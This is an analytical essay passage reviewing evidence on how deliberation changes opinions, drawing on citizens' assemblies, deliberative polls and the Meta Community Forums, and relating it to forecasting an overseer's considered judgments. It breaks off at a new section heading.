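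The steady totals don't contradict those recollections. The February vote came at the end of the deliberation phase, when most of the respondents had already made up their minds, so it doesn't show what they thought at the start. Recollections are also less reliable than surveying the same person twice. Someone who first supported assisted dying in general and later only for the terminally ill might reasonably report a change of mind, but would count as a supporter in both votes.

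Members and the public differed more on the conditions than on the principle. Hoibian and colleagues compare the convention's 76 percent with their own centre's surveys, in which more than eight in ten people accepted medically assisted suicide for the very old with an incurable illness. But 56 percent of the public would have allowed it for any adult of sound mind, whatever their health, while 22 percent of members supported access without conditions. (In the March vote, Le Quotidien du Médecin put that share at 14.7 percent.)

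Hoibian and colleagues leave open whether this gap comes from deliberation or recruitment. Recruitment is a plausible cause, since Apouey, Pénigaud and Santoro found in *Citizens' Convention on End-of-Life (France, 2022–2023)* that the convention had too many graduates and managers to be representative. The wording also differed, and the convention's own ballots were not always clear. In *Five lessons from the College of Guarantors of the French Citizens' Convention*, published in Deliberative Democracy Digest, the convention's independent guarantors asked future conventions to word their votes more carefully.

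### Why Ireland agreed and Ontario did not

Irish voters may have agreed with their assembly because they already held the same opinion. When the assembly voted in 2017, Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time* described the result as broadly in line with recent opinion. DW's *Ireland votes to overturn abortion ban* (2018) quotes Leo Varadkar, the prime minister, calling the referendum result the culmination of "a quiet revolution" over the previous 10 or 20 years. On this account, the assembly did little to persuade the public, though it may well have persuaded politicians that a referendum was safe to hold.

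Familiarity probably mattered too. The Irish had been arguing about abortion for 35 years and had voted on it more than once, while few Ontarians had ever had a reason to compare voting systems. In Manchester, initial answers predicted considered judgments better on family and morality than on court procedure. That pattern would suggest a wider gap between members and voters in Ontario than in Ireland. However, British Columbians had no more experience of the single transferable vote than Ontarians had of mixed member proportional, and most of them supported the change in 2005. They had recent reasons to be unhappy with the existing system. In 1996 the party with the most votes had lost the election, and in 2001 the winner had taken 77 of the 79 seats.

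Party campaigns are another possible explanation. The Journal reported that Ireland's health minister led the government's campaign for a Yes vote. In Ontario, the Liberal government that had set up the assembly stayed neutral, and the leader of the Conservative opposition opposed the proposal. Voters who knew little about electoral systems had no strong lead from the governing party and some reason to keep the existing system. But reform won a majority in British Columbia in 2005 even though neither main party campaigned for it, so government backing can't be essential.

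An assembly can also influence only those who know about it and trust it. Ontario's assembly drew 1,973 people to its 41 public meetings, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Electoral reform in Ontario fails to win enough votes*. About 4.4 million people had voted in the previous provincial election. The French climate convention had far more coverage, but few people knew much about it. After it published its proposals, 42 percent of people told Fabre and colleagues that they knew very well or fairly well what it was. Only about 10 percent of those who had heard of it showed good knowledge when asked to describe it, and 49 percent of the same group thought that its members did not represent the French.

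Low awareness could explain why Ontario's assembly failed to persuade the public, and fading memories of British Columbia's assembly could explain part of the drop in support there between 2005 and 2009. Awareness explains less about Ireland, where someone could easily vote Yes without having heard of the assembly. Comparing how informed and uninformed people voted wouldn't show whether awareness changed their votes, because people who follow an assembly's work probably differ from other voters in their interest in politics and support for reform.

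Some critics trace the disagreement in Ontario to the assembly itself. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, complained that organisers had carefully controlled its work, and that an intensive course on foreign voting systems had decided the outcome before the public meetings began. The invitation may also have attracted people who already wanted change, since it named electoral reform as the subject. If so, members would have favoured reform more than the public did even before deliberating, which would account for part of the gap. But some members opposed reform at the outset, and 16 members still preferred the old system at the end. Only a survey that asked members and the public the same questions before the first session could show how much of the gap already existed.

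## What deliberation causes, measured against control groups

In October 2023, a sample of Germans rated a proposal to make AI chatbots as humanlike as possible, even without informing the user. Their average rating fell from 2.76 out of 10 before a weekend of online deliberation to 2.07 after it. The average also fell in a control group of Germans who only filled in the two surveys, from 3.53 to 3.02, so deliberation may not explain all of the first group's drop.

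*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) allows for this with a *difference in differences*, which subtracts the controls' change from the participants' change. Here that gives −0.69 − (−0.50) = −0.19, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. Comparing participants only before and after would have attributed the full −0.69 to deliberation, more than three times as much.

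### Why answers change anyway

News could also cause opinions to change. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues say this is unlikely in general but possible when an issue is in the headlines. The published version (2010) gives examples, including a deliberative poll on American foreign policy just before the Iraq war.

Taking the first survey can also influence people's answers to the second. Someone who has just rated dozens of proposals about chatbots may start noticing stories about them and thinking about the subject more. Survey researchers call this *panel conditioning*. Farrar and colleagues consider it an implausible explanation for the changes in deliberative polls, but the Meta control groups described below suggest that answering twice has some effect.

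Extreme answers also drift towards the middle by chance. Suppose 90 people all have a settled view of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, but on any given day each is equally likely to answer 6, 8 or 10. About 30 will answer 10 the first time. Those 30 will average about 8 the second time, a fall of two points, although nobody has changed their mind. The average for all 90 stays about the same because the 30 who first answered 6 rise by two points. Researchers who followed only the people who first answered 10 would wrongly conclude that deliberation had moderated their views.

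A control group shows all of these effects too if its members hear the same news, answer the same surveys and start with similar opinions. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries, and the comparison sometimes changed the conclusion a great deal. Ratings run from 0 to 10.

| Country and proposal | Participants' change | Controls' change | Difference | Significant? |
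|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: make chatbots humanlike without informing users | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 | No |
| Germany: let people use chatbots in their relationships without telling the other person | −0.12 | −0.57 | +0.45 | Yes |
| Germany: have chatbots rely mainly on the user's national organisations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 | Yes |
| Brazil: use past conversations without informing the user | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 | Yes |
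| United States: the same proposal | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 | Yes |
| Spain: use past conversations if users know and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 | Yes |

American participants moved significantly on 16 of the 36 proposals, but their change differed significantly from the controls' on only four. The other 12 shifts may still be real effects of deliberation, because subtracting the controls' change adds the controls' sampling error, and an effect then has to be larger to be significant. Support for relying on national organisations, for instance, rose by 0.43 among participants and 0.04 among controls, but the difference of 0.39 was not significant.

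Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 differences were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation clearly had some effect, though the data don't establish one for most individual questions.

Difference in differences can mislead if the participants and controls differed at the start. In Germany they differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before anyone deliberated, when chance would produce about two. About half of the largest German effect, on national organisations, comes from a fall among the controls, who had started 0.70 points higher than the participants. Part of that fall may have been the chance drift described above. The Brazilian and Spanish effects in the table are easier to trust because the controls' opinions hardly changed.

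All the participants and controls had told YouGov, the polling firm that recruited them, that they were interested in taking part. This helps with a common weakness of control groups, that some members would never have agreed to deliberate. But only 38.9 percent of the people invited to deliberate did so, whereas 73.8 percent of the controls completed the second survey. Deliberating for a weekend takes much more time and effort than filling in a survey, so the participants may still have been unusually willing to reconsider their opinions.

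### New Haven, 2002: one sample, two issues

Farrar and colleagues avoided much of this problem by randomising the order of discussion. All their participants came to the same event and discussed the same two issues, and the researchers surveyed them halfway through, when each person had discussed only one. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* describes this as the first rigorous evaluation of deliberative polling by a randomised trial. (J-PAL is a research network that runs and publicises such trials.)

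The event took place from 1 to 3 March 2002 in New Haven, Connecticut. Interviewers had telephoned 1,032 area residents, of whom 133 attended and 132 were included in the analysis. One issue was whether the local airport should expand its passenger flights, keep them as they were or end them. The other was whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. A town could keep all its revenue (local control), share some by voluntary agreement, share some in return for state incentives, or be required by the state to share.

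The researchers randomly assigned participants to sixteen small groups. Eight randomly chosen groups, with 64 members, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon. The other eight, with 68 members, discussed the issues in the opposite order. Everyone answered the original questions again after the morning session. On Sunday all the groups discussed both issues again, and then everyone answered the questions a third time.

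By the halfway survey, all the participants had been given the briefing materials and weeks to talk to friends and family, and had spent a morning in moderated discussion. The only systematic difference between them was which issue they had discussed that morning.

Farrar and colleagues combined the ratings into three indices from −1 to 1. One covers the airport, where a positive score means preferring expansion to closure. The other two cover revenue sharing, where a positive score means preferring the two middle options, voluntary agreements and state incentives, to local control in one index and to compulsory sharing in the other.

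| Index | Discussed first | Before | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand flights rather than end them | Airport | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| | Revenue sharing | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Middle options rather than local control | Airport | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| | Revenue sharing | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Middle options rather than compulsory sharing | Airport | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| | Revenue sharing | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

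The clearest effect was on local control. People who spent the morning discussing revenue sharing moved an average of 0.31 towards the middle options, while those who discussed the airport moved −0.01. The gap is about a sixth of the scale's length, and one that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. When the airport-first participants turned to revenue sharing, they also moved towards the middle, by 0.32. Briefing materials and weeks of anticipation had barely changed the average answer to this question before people discussed it on site.

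On compulsory sharing, the halfway comparison was inconclusive (0.09 against 0.04). The participants who discussed the airport first moved significantly further in the second half, but by then everyone had discussed both issues, which makes that comparison harder to interpret.

The airport results were weaker. By the halfway survey, support for expansion had fallen by 0.17 among participants who had discussed the airport and by 0.08 among those who had not. If discussion had no effect, a gap at least that wide would still arise by chance about two times in five. Farrar and colleagues attribute most of the movement to reading and conversation at home before the weekend. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group that stayed away altogether, so it can't separate the effect of home study from that of news or of answering the questions a second time. Participants also gave their first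 answers by telephone and their later ones on paper.

People who had discussed an issue learned more about it than people who had not. By the halfway point, correct answers to two factual questions about revenue sharing had increased by 40 percentage points among those who had discussed it and by 6 points among those who had not. For two questions about the airport, the increases were 16 and 9 points. Two questions per issue are a limited measure of knowledge, but the 34-point gap on revenue sharing is hard to dismiss.

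Discussion also gave people's preferences more structure. The four options for revenue sharing can go on a line from least to most sharing, and a ranking fits that line if options become less attractive the further they are from the person's favourite. Someone who ranks local control first and compulsory sharing second doesn't fit. The largest group of participants whose rankings fitted a common line grew from 52 percent of the sample before the event to 80 percent by the end. By halfway, the group had grown from 47 to 78 percent among those who had discussed revenue sharing, but only from 56 to 63 percent among those who had not. On the airport issue, it grew from 77 percent before the event to 81 percent by the end.

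When everyone's ranking fits the same line, majority votes can't go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A forecaster can also infer more of someone's ranking from their first choice alone. For example, a person who fits the line and puts local control first must put compulsory sharing last.

### Whether unfamiliar questions move more

Over the whole experiment, average opinion moved by 0.11 on airport expansion and by 0.36 and 0.22 on the two revenue-sharing indices. Farrar and colleagues think familiarity explains the difference. In the year before the event, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. People who have heard both sides of an argument for years may already be near the opinion they would reach if fully informed, or so entrenched that a weekend of deliberation can't change their minds.

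That matters for predicting an overseer's answers to new questions, but the New Haven evidence comes from comparing only two issues, which differ in many ways besides press coverage. In their manuscript, Farrar and colleagues guess that familiarity is the cause, while in the published abstract they write that the pattern was "as expected".

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* reports that, across seven deliberative polls, average opinion moved less when participants knew more beforehand, with a correlation of −0.61. With only seven polls, however, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in seven. The polls also didn't differ enormously in average net change, which ranged from 0.068 to 0.117.

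All of these figures describe net change, but predicting one overseer's answers requires accounting for gross change, meaning how much individuals move. Farrar and colleagues don't report individual changes, but their spread can be estimated from the standard errors. Multiplying the standard error of an average change by the square root of the number of people gives the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual changes vary around the average. It was about 0.61 on the airport (0.053 × √132) and about 0.52 on revenue sharing against local control (0.045 × √132).

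Individuals therefore seem to have moved about as much on the familiar issue as on the unfamiliar one. On the airport their shifts mostly cancelled out, while on revenue sharing more of them moved the same way. A forecaster who knew the average shift in advance would have predicted individuals' opinions slightly more accurately on revenue sharing than on the airport. The comparison is rough, because the revenue-sharing index averages two ratings, which smooths out some random variation.

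The Manchester results suggest otherwise, since individuals there changed their answers more often on court procedure than on family and morality, but that poll had no control group. On balance, unfamiliarity probably makes average opinion move further. It is uncertain whether it also makes an individual's considered judgment harder to predict from the initial answer.

### How well one answer predicts the next

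The two Meta Community Forums provide much larger control groups. According to Meta, the 2022 forum covered 32 countries and was about how far platform owners should protect people from bullying and harassment in the metaverse (shared virtual spaces). Chang and colleagues analysed the 2023 forum, on chatbots, country by country. Goyal and colleagues compare 6,342 people who deliberated in 2022 with 6,101 controls on 71 questions, and 1,529 who deliberated in 2023 with 1,094 controls on 44.

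They measure reshuffling with Kendall's rank correlation (τ), the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who reverse it.

Take four people who rate a proposal from 0 to 10, two of whom start level.

| Person | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | 2 | 3 |
| Goran | 5 | 8 |
| Hana | 5 | 4 |
| Ivo | 9 | 7 |

Farah, Goran, Hana and Ivo form six pairs. Four pairs keep their order, because Farah stays below the other three and Hana stays below Ivo. One pair reverses, because Goran starts below Ivo and ends above him. Goran and Hana, the sixth pair, start tied.

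Ties are common on an eleven-point scale. Goyal and colleagues break them by adding a random number smaller than 0.1 to each person's answers, using the same number in both surveys. If Goran's number is larger than Hana's, he starts just above her and stays there, which makes τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. If hers is larger, the pair reverses and τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. These chance differences average out in a sample of thousands. Two people who tie in both surveys always count as keeping their order.

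When every tie is broken, the share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ) / 2. The table gives medians across questions, except in the last two rows.

| | 2022: deliberated | 2022: controls | 2023: deliberated | 2023: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (τ) | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that keep their order | 62% | 65% | 66% | 69% |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
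| Drift towards the middle | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| "No opinion" answers, before → after | 7.3% → 3.3% | 9.4% → 7.6% | 9.2% → 5.9% | 8.3% → 8.2% |

The correlation between people's first and second answers was lower among those who deliberated than among those who only answered twice, on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023. Goyal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that participants genuinely reconsidered their positions. The result is consistent with that, but the correlation would also fall if people answered more erratically at the end of a long event.

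The correlation between the controls' answers in the two surveys matters more for prediction. If someone had picked two of the 2022 controls and guessed that the one who was more favourable in the first survey would also be more favourable in the second, the guess would have been right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Deliberation lowered the figure only to 62 percent. Most of the change in participants' relative positions in these forums would therefore have happened without deliberation.

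The rank correlation can be low even if few people switched between support and opposition, because many pairs start one point apart on an eleven-point scale and small moves are enough to reverse them. The topics were also new to many respondents, and some members of YouGov's volunteer panels may answer carelessly. The controls were more consistent in 2023, when the subject was chatbots, than in 2022, when it was the metaverse. About 60 percent of the 2023 participants had already used chatbots, which fits the idea that people answer less consistently about unfamiliar things, although the two forums also differed in countries and questions.

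These results mean that even the initial answer is a noisy target for a predictor. Part of any gap between a forecast and an overseer's considered judgment would exist even if the overseer had only answered the same question again a week later. A professional judging requests in their own field may well be more consistent than a member of the public rating rules for virtual worlds. Asking the overseer some questions twice, with no study in between, would test this.

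### Agreement and extreme opinions

Before-and-after comparisons are particularly misleading about whether deliberation brings people's opinions closer together. The usual measure of disagreement is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In 2022, variance fell on 43 of the 71 questions among people who deliberated, but it fell on 69 among the controls, who did not deliberate, and the typical fall was larger.

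The drift of extreme answers can't by itself explain why the controls' answers converged. In the earlier example of 90 people, some leave the extremes, but others who happen to give extreme answers the second time replace them, so the spread stays the same. Goyal and colleagues attribute the convergence to panel conditioning, perhaps because people think a little more about a question they have seen before.

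Relative to that baseline, deliberation had no consistent effect on agreement. It left people slightly less united than answering twice would have done in 2022, and slightly more united in 2023. The changes also varied much more from question to question among participants than among controls. In 2023, the variance of participants' answers fell by more than a tenth on 20 of the 44 questions, compared with 6 for controls. In 2022, variance rose on more than a third of the questions that participants discussed. A forecaster therefore can't assume that considered judgments will be closer together than initial answers.

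Goyal and colleagues measure drift towards the middle by correlating each person's first answer with the change that follows and reversing the sign. A positive figure means that people who start high tend to come down and people who start low tend to go up. Chance alone would produce a figure of 1/√2, or about 0.71, if everyone picked a number at random both times.

The controls' median drift was 0.58 in 2022 and 0.53 in 2023, so nearly all of the drift among participants would have occurred without deliberation. On a given question, participants typically moved 0.019 more than controls in 2022 and 0.048 more in 2023. Both differences are statistically significant but small. Extreme partisans in Dallas moved much more relative to their controls, perhaps because they met in person for four days and because the researchers analysed the proposals that had divided the parties most sharply.

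### From no opinion to an opinion

Both Meta surveys let people answer "no opinion". In 2022, the share who did so fell by 4.0 percentage points among those who deliberated and 1.8 points among the controls. In 2023, it fell by 3.3 points and 0.1 points. Deliberation therefore accounts for a fall of about 2 points in the first forum and 3 in the second. In a third online event, whose discussion transcripts Goyal and colleagues also studied, the share fell from 14.0 to 3.2 percent, but there was no control group, so we can't tell how much of this would have happened anyway.

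These falls are evidence that deliberation helps some people form an opinion where they had none, but weaker evidence that those opinions are firm. After several hours of discussion, people may feel they ought to have a view, so a 5 or a 6 on the final survey might be little more than a guess.

Goyal and colleagues leave these people out of their other calculations because a rank correlation requires a number from both surveys. They acknowledge that this could bias the results if people who form a view during deliberation differ from those who already had one. Their measure of reshuffling therefore excludes people like the undecided members of the South Korean reactor panel. The no-change forecast can't be applied to them either, because they gave no initial answer.

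## Whether reading, discussion or group pressure changes minds

Control groups can show that a weekend of deliberation changed people's answers, but not which part of the weekend changed them. To find out, researchers have surveyed participants between stages, tested what they learned and analysed transcripts of their discussions.

The cause of opinion change matters for prediction because a forecaster can read the briefing materials in advance but not the discussion, which depends on who is in the group and what they happen to say.

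### Before the discussion starts

If information changes minds, opinions should shift while people are learning about an issue, before they debate it. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, looked for this in a citizens' jury, a small minipublic, on the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through World Heritage rainforest in north-east Australia. In January 2000, twelve randomly selected residents of the region spent four days visiting the road, questioning technical experts and community representatives, and writing a report. Niemeyer had them rank five policy options before and after deliberation, and studied their beliefs and values at three points.

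The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer think that much of what the jurors did in the information phase was "deliberation within", or private reflection. They suggest that this reflection may matter far more than theories of deliberation imply, since those theories mostly emphasise talking.

Twelve people are a very small sample. The jurors also received the information before their formal discussion, so the easiest changes of mind may already have happened by the time they began it. If they had debated first and heard the witnesses afterwards, the debate might have looked more important. Opinions also moved most during the information phase in three later citizens' juries on wind farms, but those juries followed the same order. The Bloomfield jurors also did much more than read, so their experience doesn't show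 what a written briefing alone would have done.

Europolis, a deliberative poll held near Brussels from 29 to 31 May 2009, had a larger sample. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, analysed the answers of 348 people from across the European Union who discussed immigration and climate change. They answered surveys at recruitment in April, on arrival, at the end of the event and in August. A control group of 729 people answered only the April and August surveys. All scores below run from 0 to 10.

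| Measure | April | Arrival | End of event | August | Controls, April → August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigrants | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 | 5.08 → 5.10 |
| Immigration is a serious problem | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 | 5.60 → 5.61 |
| Fight climate change even if it hurts the economy | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 5.56 → 5.80 |
| Climate change is a serious problem | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 | 7.49 → 7.62 |

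On all four measures, more than half of the change between April and the end of the event happened before participants arrived. On the climate trade-off, for example, the average rose by 0.42 before the event and by 0.36 during it. By the time they arrived, participants had received briefing materials and knew they would soon discuss the issues. They had also lived through several weeks of a European election campaign, and the controls didn't answer a survey in May, so the early change can't all be credited to the briefing.

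In the New Haven experiment, by contrast, weeks of preparation barely changed average opinion on one issue, local control of tax revenue. Preparation seems to change opinions a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others, perhaps depending on whether people read the materials and whether anyone around them is talking about the subject.

### Whether people who learn more change more

If opinions change because people learn facts, those who learn the most should usually change the most. Earlier deliberative polls seemed to confirm this. Sanders notes that several studies, including Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell's work on Manchester, found that knowledge gains were an important part of deliberation's effect on attitudes.

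Some earlier studies used people's knowledge at the end as a stand-in for what they had learned. A reason to do this is that someone who starts with a nearly perfect score can't improve much. But someone who knew the answers all along can also score high at the end, so a link between final scores and opinion change might reflect the kind of person who follows politics rather than learning.

At Europolis, participants' scores on a six-point knowledge quiz rose while the controls' scores hardly changed. Yet participants whose scores rose the most did not become significantly more favourable to immigrants, greener or more pro-European than the rest. Sanders also tested final scores and found a significant link with only one of eight attitudes.

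Learning could still have mattered if it pushed people in opposite directions. The political scientist John Zaller found that knowledge can reinforce the views people already hold. In that case, learning more would make supporters of immigration more favorable and opponents more hostile, and a test for movement in one direction would miss both shifts.

In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) studied an online deliberative poll on national issues held in January 2004, during the American presidential primaries. He compared how far each person's opinions moved, in either direction, with how much they improved on 31 knowledge questions. He found a significant link on only one issue, where people who learned more changed their opinions less.

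Twenty-four of those 31 questions asked where the candidates stood. People can learn a candidate's position on free trade without changing their own, so the test may have missed the knowledge that affects opinions. Westwood also compared opinion change with answers to questions about the same issue, and again found no clear pattern.

Westwood suggests that his results differ from those of earlier polls because of the subjects discussed. Many deliberative polls cover obscure policies, on which people start with little knowledge and form an opinion as they learn. His participants discussed the Iraq war and free trade, on which many already had firm views. This explanation would fit the New Haven results, where knowledge and average opinion both changed most on the less familiar issue. An overseer facing an unfamiliar technical question may therefore respond to new facts more than Westwood's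 voters did.

### What people hear in their groups

If discussion changes minds, opinions in groups that read the same briefing should shift in different directions when their members say different things. Goyal and colleagues tested this with transcripts from *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 online event for students from 38 American colleges and universities. In 116 small groups, 617 students discussed eight proposals, including a national popular vote for president and a monthly grant of $1,000 for every adult.

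The researchers used OpenAI's language models to label each of 6,232 statements as opposed to the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2), and to score it from 1 to 5 for justification and for novelty. Labelling stance is hard even for people, and when four graduate students labelled 40 of the statements, all four agreed on only 15. In 150 of 160 comparisons, the model's label was at least as close to the other raters' average as a single student's label was.

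Goyal and colleagues compared the average support each group expressed for a proposal during discussion with the change in the group's average rating of it, controlling for the group's initial opinion, the proposal and the length of the discussion. Groups whose discussion was supportive rather than neutral, a difference of one point on a 0 to 2 scale, tended to shift 1.60 points further towards the proposal on a 0 to 10 scale.

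This correlation doesn't show that the discussion caused the shift. Students already persuaded by the briefing would speak in favour of the proposal and then rate it more highly, even if nobody in the group influenced them. Goyal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for students who said nothing about the proposal, on average 28 percent of each group. Among these students, each additional point of support expressed in their group went with a shift of 1.19 points.

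The result for silent students makes it more likely that listening changed minds, because their own words can't have contributed to the measure of support. It doesn't prove this, because people who agree with what they hear may see no need to speak. The silent members of a supportive group may therefore be those who were already starting to favor the proposal.

The link between expressed support and opinion shift was stronger in groups that justified their statements better. In a group with average justification, each additional point of expressed support went with a shift of 1.60. In a group scoring one point higher on justification, the shift was 2.07. Among silent students, the corresponding shifts were 1.19 and 2.10.

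Novelty had no significant effect of this kind, and Goyal and colleagues conclude that justifying a position may matter more than introducing new information. But the estimate for novelty is too imprecise to support much of a contrast, because its margin of error includes an effect nearly as large as the one for justification. "Justification" here meant that a statement included examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point, so a vivid story could score well even if the argument was unsound.

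Westwood examined who was speaking to whom. The 264 people in his analysis met in 15 groups for five one-hour sessions by voice chat. Of their 2,332 statements on the issues, 821 were replies or remarks to a particular person. About 89 percent of these gave some justification, compared with 69 percent of statements to the whole group.

He then counted the justified statements each participant received from people more liberal than they were on the issue, and from people more conservative. On all four issues he analysed, each additional statement from a more liberal member was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative members were associated with smaller conservative shifts, of 0.06 to 0.10 points each, on three of the four issues. The liberal shifts are large for a single statement, given that the whole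 sample's average moved by no more than 0.30 points on any of these issues.

Westwood concludes that persuasion between individuals drives most opinion change, but part of his result could come from the chance drift described earlier. Someone who starts at the conservative end of the scale has more group members to their left, so they will tend to receive more statements from people to their left and to drift left anyway. Westwood's model controls for party and for how far people started from their group's median, but not for which side of the median they started on.

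### What Europolis left unexplained

Sanders used data from one event to test five explanations for why participants' attitudes changed. Participants had moved significantly more than the controls on seven of eight attitudes, four of which were about the EU itself, although the EU wasn't on the agenda.

People who agree to attend may change their minds more easily. Sanders reweighted the participants to match the controls on gender, education and interest in politics, and the estimated effect on attitudes to immigrants went from 0.38 to 0.41. Differences in these three characteristics therefore don't explain the change, but he couldn't measure willingness to reconsider.

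The other four explanations were that participants learned more, that they belonged to a group that discussed well, that they conformed to their group's average opinion, and that they heard or read something that clarified their thinking. For the last explanation, participants rated how useful they found the documents, the experts, the politicians and informal conversations. If participants conformed, their opinions should have moved toward their group's starting average.

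These tests found almost no evidence of links between the measures and the attitudes. The published results cover eight measures and eight attitudes, or 64 possible links. About three would look significant by chance, and four were significant, one of them in the wrong direction. (Sanders counts nine measures and 72 links, which leads to the same conclusion.) Without the significant measures, the models explained one to three percentage points less of the variation.

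These tests could have missed real causes. Participants' ratings of a discussion are a poor substitute for a record of it, and Sanders had independent measures of quality for only seven of the 25 groups. If an expert convinced half the audience and annoyed the other half, the tests would also have shown no effect. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2014 study of 13 Europolis discussions in which Gerber and colleagues did find that statements backed by reasons led to more opinion change.

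The evidence against conformity has a similar limit. Sanders compared people's views in April and August, so he would have missed anyone who went along with their group in May and returned to their old views at home. But Westwood, who surveyed people when deliberation ended, also found no consistent movement towards the group's initial position.

Sanders suggests that the pressure may have come from the event as a whole. He writes that liberal-minded academics usually organise deliberative polls, and that their outlook may influence participants however hard they try to be neutral. The shift towards the EU fits this idea, since participants spent three pleasant days in a hotel at the EU's expense with people from all over the EU. But an earlier EU-wide deliberative poll on Turkey's possible membership produced no such shift. Sanders proposes testing the idea by running events that differ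 only in presentation style.

### When a change of mind is an improvement

A survey would record the same shift in two groups that became equally keen on a wealth tax, even if the members of one had worked out how the tax would operate and the members of the other had deferred to their most confident speaker.

In *Change for the Better?*, Neblo argues that the case for deliberation depends on this difference. Supporters often point out that deliberation is attractive in theory and changes opinions in practice, but this shows that the new opinions are better only if people changed their minds mainly by giving and weighing reasons. Deliberation wastes everyone's time if the cause has nothing to do with the merits of the issue, and it can make existing inequalities worse if the cause is status or pressure to conform.

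Neblo tested the premise in 1995 with 270 students at six universities in the American Midwest. They discussed affirmative action, gay people in the military and a flat income tax in 54 groups of five people who already knew one another. The groups had no moderator, and each had to reach a decision. The students also gave their own answers about five weeks before and five weeks after the discussion.

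Some students seem to have changed their views because of the arguments. Those who opposed letting gay people serve in the military often dropped their opposition when someone compared the ban to racial segregation in the army, which President Truman had ended. Students' feelings about Black people also became less predictive of their views on affirmative action, mainly because the views of students with hostile feelings moved closer to those of the other students.

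Students also moved towards group members whose opinions they had earlier said they respected, but not towards friends or people they trusted. This effect was stronger in better discussions, clearly on military service and less certainly on affirmative action. That suggests students were listening to arguments as well as deferring to people. But Neblo measured the respected members' opinions after the discussion, so the students and the members they respected may simply have responded to the same argument.

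The flat tax discussions were much worse. Students lacked the background to discuss the subject, and more than a third of the groups confused a flat tax with a simpler tax code. On this issue alone, students with dominant personalities had significantly more influence on the group's decision, and members of racial minorities had less. Group pressure may therefore have more effect when people know too little to answer a confident speaker.

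The rules of an event may also matter. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, a meta-analysis, links voting and the strategic involvement of interest groups to weaker reasoning among participants.

### What a forecaster would need to know

If reading the briefing causes most of the change in opinion, a forecaster can read it too and estimate how it would affect someone with a given initial opinion. In the earlier example of the customer records, a forecaster with access to the contract might spot the clause that would change the overseer's mind. If the answer depended on what the colleague from the legal department said, the forecaster would also need to know what she would say and how much the overseer respected her judgment.

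Reading and discussion both seem to change opinions. Everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing, so its effect is more likely to be a shared shift. What people hear in discussion varies from group to group, which matters less for the average of a large poll than for one overseer's answer. The briefing materials could therefore be enough to forecast the poll's average but not the overseer's answer.

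Knowing the overseer's general outlook may help less than hoped in predicting their considered answer. Before the discussions, Neblo could predict students' views on affirmative action fairly well from their ideology, demographics, political knowledge and feelings about the groups concerned. When the same information was used to predict their views afterwards, a standard measure of fit fell from 0.35 to 0.11. On military service it fell from 0.32 to 0.21. *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation* gives some reason to expect the opposite, since in two minipublics deliberation seemed to bring people's stated preferences closer to what they really wanted. Both findings can hold if people's politics and background don't reveal what they really want on a particular question. A predictor would then have to learn this from how the overseer had decided similar cases after studying them.

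## Whether a second deliberation would give the same answer

How well anyone can forecast a considered judgment depends partly on how closely a second deliberation would match the first. If two deliberative polls on the same question, run the same way in the same month, found 60 and 45 percent in favour, no single forecast could be right about both. Organisers rarely run the same poll twice, so most of the evidence comes from comparing small groups within a poll, separate panels on the same subject, and answers the same people gave months apart.

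### Drawing a different sample

Even a perfect repeat would involve different people. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people supports something, the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), measures how far that result typically falls from the one the whole population would give. For 500 people and support near 50 percent, it is about 2.2 points. Sampling alone would make two such polls differ by more than 6 points about one time in twenty.

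That calculation assumes 500 independent answers, but people who spend a weekend in the same group hear the same things. If each group has *m* members and final answers within a group have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the result is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The groups in Dallas averaged about 13 people, so even a small correlation of 0.05, assumed for illustration, would multiply the variance by 1.6 and raise the standard error from 2.2 points to 2.8.

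This matters more when the vote is close. In South Korea, 59.5 percent of 471 panel members voted to finish the two reactors, which is more than three standard errors above half, even with the same allowance for groups. A second panel drawn the same way would almost certainly have reached the same verdict. Ireland's assembly voted only 50 to 39 to replace the abortion article rather than delete it. If its members were a random sample, a second assembly would have had about a one in five chance of voting for deletion.

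### Like-minded groups and mixed groups

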